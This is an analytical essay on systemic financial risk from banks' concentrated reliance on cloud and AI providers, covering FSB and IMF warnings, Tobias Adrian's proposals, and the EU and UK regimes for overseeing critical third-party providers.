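On 31 August 2026, Adrian's last day in his post, the FSB (2026) released a letter that Andrew Bailey, its chair, had written to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20, a group of major economies. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote that the most immediate concern about the most advanced AI models was their effect on cyber risk. He asked governments to support the safe release of these models, and financial firms to ensure that they and their critical technology suppliers could recover from an attack.

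Bailey also wrote that AI could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks enough to damage confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). According to The Record, he told firms to prepare for several institutions losing service at the same time, and to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

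That last demand reflects a difference between attacks and accidents. Amazon's engineers could restore service in hours because the customers' data was intact. An attacker may overwrite the data and may have altered the backups weeks earlier. The British government's National Risk Register includes a scenario of this kind, in which recovery could take years and people withdraw their money because they no longer trust their balances. The scenario is a worst case for planning, not a forecast.

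The IMF still treated the subject as one of its main concerns after Adrian left. In their article on the October 2026 GFSR, Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that a major incident at a bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could spread through the financial system. But they mention cloud providers only as one of these four examples, and they don't discuss many banks depending on the same AI model. The report's two specialised chapters were on hedge funds and tokenisation, according to the contents listed in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026).

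### Are large providers safer than the banks they serve?

Cloud companies can reasonably respond, as a Google Cloud director did in 2021, that they can protect a bank better than it can protect itself. They employ more security specialists than almost any bank, they can repair their own machines centrally, and they are among the first to get new defensive tools.

The IMF's 2024 data offer modest support. Technology suppliers to large financial firms generally had security ratings as high as the firms' own, which doesn't show that a large bank gains security by outsourcing. A small bank probably has more to gain, since its own defences are likely to be weaker. A Bank of England working paper found that small and medium-sized British banks and building societies benefit more from the cloud in attracting customers, according to HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup 14 Aug 2026* (2026), but that finding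 concerns competition rather than security.

Even a much safer provider may leave the system worse off, depending on how much harm results when banks fail together. If 100 banks run their own systems and each has a 5% chance of suffering a serious attack in a given year, an average of five are hit each year. If all 100 move to a provider with a 0.5% chance, the average falls to half a bank a year, but an attack, expected about once in 200 years, hits all 100. The move makes the system safer overall only if losing all the banks together does less than 1,000 times the harm of losing one, or less than ten times the harm per bank. That might easily be true of a brief interruption, but it might not be true of a week without payments, with no unaffected bank to turn to.

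AI makes the shared provider a more attractive target, because attempts that take less effort are worth making more often when the payoff is so large. But it also makes the 100 separate banks less safe. They run much of the same software, so an attacker with a fast model could go after many of them in the same week, and each would have to install its own patch. A good provider could repair its systems once for everyone. If AI makes attacks on widely used software common, keeping banks on separate machines will protect the financial system less than it used to.

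The reply is much stronger for the few largest cloud companies than for the rest of the supply chain. Trellance was also a shared provider, and its customers were small lenders of the kind that gain most from outsourcing. A large cloud company can also secure its own data centres without securing the software that customers or smaller vendors run in them. A bank's cyber risk therefore depends only partly on how secure its cloud provider is, and may depend more on the least secure company with access to its systems.

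## What does Adrian want regulators to do, and would it work?

Individual banks can't see the dependencies they share, so in July 2026 Adrian asked central banks and supervisors to map the financial system's AI dependencies, set minimum resilience standards for key providers, and plan for outages that hit many institutions at once. He also warned them against rules that steer firms towards a few approved suppliers. He didn't explain how to do any of this, though the June Note gives more detail.

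### What the proposals require

A system-wide map would have to trace each important service back through several companies. Suppose three banks buy customer-service software from three vendors. Two of the vendors use the same AI model, which runs on the cloud that the third vendor rents. Each bank's records show a different supplier, but a failure at that cloud would stop the software at all three banks. An authority can discover this only if it combines the banks' records and knows what the vendors buy.

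IMF staff proposed a narrower kind of mapping in the October 2024 GFSR. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024) summarised its chapter on capital markets in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*. They recommended that regulators require financial institutions to regularly map how their data, models and supporting technology depend on one another. This would produce a separate map for each institution, while Adrian's version would also show where those maps overlap.

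Minimum standards could specify how quickly a provider must restore a service, how often it must test its backups, and what it must tell customers during an outage, though Adrian suggested no figures.

Planning for correlated outages differs from ordinary continuity planning, which tends to assume that other institutions are still working. A bank may plan to send urgent payments through a partner bank, but that won't help if the partner uses the same provider. Finding these shared dependencies requires comparing different institutions' plans, which usually only an authority can do.

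In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues make seven recommendations, mainly about cyber risk. They want authorities to examine how replaceable the major cloud and AI companies are, including when a bank gets its AI "embedded" in another vendor's product. Where the law allows, authorities should also assess the providers' own resilience. They also want supervisors to use joint exercises to simulate the financial consequences of an outage as well as the technical ones. An exercise might start with a cloud failure, then test which banks would run short of cash and whether any would have to sell assets at low prices to raise it.

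On incident reporting, they recommend that financial firms promptly notify supervisors of serious cyber incidents, list the functions and dependencies affected, and give updates on recovery. If countries used the same categories and thresholds, supervisors could spot a common cause sooner. The other four recommendations cover AI threats in risk monitoring, coordination with sectors such as energy and telecommunications, international cooperation on AI governance, and adequate staff and money for supervision.

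### Regulating companies or activities

A regulator can't impose a standard on a provider without legal power over it. In his 2021 speech, Adrian compared two ways of regulating technology groups. Entity-based regulation applies to a licensed company or group. Supervisors monitor and inspect it, and press it to change course before something goes wrong. Activity-based regulation, such as rules against money laundering, applies to anyone who carries out a particular activity. It usually sets detailed requirements and relies on fines.

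Activity-based rules can cover a technology company that isn't a bank. But the law must define the activity precisely, so companies can design services that fall just outside the definition. Supervisors also have less room to act early, and enforcement is difficult across borders. Adrian favoured a mixed approach, which the IMF had recommended in 2014 for shadow banking (lending outside the regular banking system). Authorities would identify risks by activity, wherever they arose, but supervise each company as a whole, with requirements tailored to what it does.

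Adrian saw an obstacle in that the most powerful tools belong to a technology group's home country, while most countries only host its business. Some hosts lack the leverage to make a foreign group comply, and some home authorities lack the legal mandate to use them. Even a willing home authority might need years to act, since the finance industry had fought earlier attempts to designate companies other than banks as systemically important. In the meantime, he suggested that hosts work through the banks they already supervise, apply activity-based rules where they can, and encourage codes of conduct and disclosure.

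Most of this concerned technology groups that offer financial services themselves, but the problem of home and host countries applies just as much to a cloud company that only supplies banks.

### What the law covers now

The European Union and Britain have since gone further than Adrian expected of most host countries. Both can designate a provider as a critical third party if many institutions depend on it, and financial authorities then oversee it directly.

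The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. In November that year, the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designated 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists criteria including a provider's systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and the availability of alternatives. A lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. DORA allows fines for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the provider's service.

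British regulators have stronger powers on paper. They can make and enforce rules specifically for critical third parties, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The rules came into force in January 2025 but applied to no companies until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's designations of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle subsidiaries took effect. Designated providers must regularly assure regulators about their services, test their resilience, join some exercises with financial firms and report major incidents, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties*.

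On 17 November the Treasury designated five more companies, Bloomberg, BlackRock, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The British regime resembles Adrian's mix, since the Treasury designates a company but regulators oversee only the systemic services the company supplies to finance.

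Neither the EU nor Britain has designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops its own models, but the British designation is for its cloud subsidiary. Adrian wrote in July that European and British frameworks explicitly cover critical AI vendors. The law allows regulators to cover these vendors, but regulators had not done so when he wrote. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but they gave no timetable. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

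The United States is best placed to regulate the providers as entities, in Adrian's terms, because most of the largest are based there, but it has no comparable public system of designation. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank regulators examine services that outside companies perform for banks. Otherwise, regulators mostly rely on guidance to the banks themselves, and they are now narrowing some of it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies clarified that their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test and control their models, does not apply to generative AI or AI agents.

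### Can authorities see far enough?

DORA already provides part of a map. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the European authorities used data from these registers to choose the 19 providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). From 2027, British firms will have to report more detail about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

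Suppliers' suppliers are harder to find. On the day the EU published its list, an outage hit Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites but was not on the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that regulators may be able to oversee such companies by checking how designated providers manage their subcontractors. Those checks won't reveal much about a small software vendor that is outside the regime and has built its product on someone else's AI model.

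A register of AI dependencies can also go out of date quickly, because a vendor can switch models with a software update. A complete map would be very useful to an attacker, so authorities would have to restrict who could see it. These are reasons to start with services that banks can't operate without, such as payments, rather than try to record every AI tool. Even an incomplete map of those services could show that several large banks depend on the same data centre.

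Incident reports can fill some of the gaps, because an outage reveals dependencies that nobody had listed. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that the first annual report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to third parties. That share is large enough to justify attention to suppliers, although most failures had other causes. But a count of incidents doesn't measure their severity, and a single failure at a shared provider could do more damage than hundreds of small faults inside banks.

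### Can a host country enforce its standards?

*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that European regulators may still have limited control over American cloud companies. Three of the first four companies Britain designated are Irish or regional subsidiaries. The Amazon fault that disrupted Lloyds Bank in October 2025 happened in Virginia. A British regulator can require Amazon's European subsidiary to explain how it limits its dependence on Virginia, but engineers in America may decide whether to redesign the system.

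Staffing is another limit. The European authorities planned to begin oversight in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two for each designated company, although staff from national authorities join the examination teams. The teams can check whether a provider tests its backups, but they can't inspect all its software.

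As a last resort, DORA lets regulators tell banks to stop using a provider. This power is hardest to use against large cloud companies, where it matters most, because a quick exit would risk causing the disruption regulators wanted to prevent. A long deadline would make the threat more believable, as would evidence that banks had rehearsed the move.

Still, countries with large markets have influence. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all publicly supported the aims of the British regime or promised to cooperate, and none is likely to stop serving London's banks over a resilience test. A small developing country can't count on the same response. It could benefit from improvements that larger markets obtain, since providers often use the same systems everywhere, but it would have no say in which services got priority. The EU and British authorities agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on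 overseeing providers. Sharing their findings more widely would help countries that can't conduct their own inspections.

### Is a second provider worth the cost?

Regulators can also ask banks to prepare alternatives. In November 2026 the European Central Bank recommended that financial institutions map their AI and cloud dependencies and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

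Form3, one of the newly designated British companies, runs its payment services on several clouds at once, so if one fails, the others are already working. This is much harder for a bank with decades-old systems. The bank must pay for spare capacity, employ people who understand each cloud, and keep account balances identical in all of them. The software that coordinates the clouds can also fail.

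Paying for a second provider can greatly reduce outages, but the benefit depends on how reliably the bank can switch. Suppose a bank's provider is down on 0.5% of days, or nearly two days a year. If the bank adds an equally reliable provider that fails independently, and the switch always works, it loses both on the same day about once in 110 years. If the switch fails one time in ten, the bank loses service about once in five years. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the switch, so the bank would gain more from practising it than from adding a third provider.

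Even switching perfectly between two providers won't help if both rent from the same data-centre company and it fails. Two AI products built on the same model could also fail together. Just requiring banks to have two suppliers could therefore cost a lot and add little protection. A better rule would require banks to show that they can run their most important services after losing a particular provider, and let them decide how. For some services, a slower manual process may be enough.

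### Could the rules strengthen the largest companies?

Strict standards can favour large providers because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with thousands of bank customers can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and tests over all of them, but a new competitor can't. Banks may also treat designation as a mark of quality, even though the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) distinguishes designation from authorisation.

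AI companies' interest in DORA gives some reason to take this seriously. Providers that the authorities haven't designated can apply to join, and Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said in Paris that AI companies had expressed interest. They may want clearer rules, but they may also expect the status to help them sell to cautious banks. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports a related complaint about the EU's separate rules on AI. The researchers argue that regulators' reliance on large companies' infrastructure and expertise gives those companies influence over how the rules work.

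Direct oversight partly works against entrenchment, because its heaviest duties fall on companies that are already large. The greater danger may be the checks that banks must apply to every supplier, because a compliance officer can more easily approve a famous company with a thick file of audit reports than a capable newcomer. Adrian acknowledged that authorities must balance the benefits of familiar suppliers against the risk of concentration, but he offered no method. Regulators could reduce the problem by scaling the checks to the importance of the service, so that a small provider could start with less critical work.

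Regulators could also use competition law. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the European Commission planned to apply its Digital Markets Act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Adrian cited it in 2021 as a tool for host countries. Rules that made it easier to move data between clouds would help banks leave a provider, but not quickly enough to deal with a sudden outage.

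### The case for lighter rules

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that guidance can prevent banks from adopting useful technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech published on 1 May, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had applied the old model-risk guidance beyond its purpose and that guidance on outside suppliers had long been "vague in its scope and application". She wants supervisors to concentrate on problems that could cause a bank to fail. She also stressed that small banks have fewer resources than large ones but still need new tools, including AI that finds weaknesses in their defences.

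Bowman's argument has some force even if one shares Adrian's concern. A bank that needs weeks of paperwork to approve a second AI model is less likely to keep one ready, so lighter approval could make providers easier to replace. There are complaints about complexity in Europe too. In October 2026, people affected by DORA asked for changes to make it more practical, according to The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026).

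But supervisors who look for threats to each bank can miss a risk that many banks share. Direct oversight of providers could also reduce the burden on small banks, which have little chance of persuading a cloud company to open its systems to them. A regulator could inspect the company once and share what it learned. Bowman's argument is therefore stronger against making every bank do more paperwork than against overseeing the few companies they all use.

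### The case for European providers

Some European officials want to reduce the dependence itself. In February 2026 Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU's financial services commissioner, said Europe must keep control of the key technologies behind its economies, as Howcroft reported for Reuters. At the same event, Maijoor called for less reliance on technology firms from outside the region and said some financial institutions were already using a wider range of suppliers.

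Their best argument concerns the geopolitical trigger, in which a foreign government orders a provider to stop. A second American provider might be subject to the same order, but a European one under European law might keep operating.

However, if every bank moved to the same European company, that company could be as much a single point of failure as an American one. A new provider might also still depend on American chips and software, and it might be less reliable or less secure for years. Banks would then accept more ordinary outages in return for protection against a rare one caused by politics.

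European banks could keep their main systems where they are and maintain a smaller European backup for payments and account records. The backup would need to work for days or weeks without support from the main provider, but it wouldn't need to match everything that provider sells. This would cost far less than replacing the American cloud companies, and regulators could test it by asking banks to run on the backup for a weekend.
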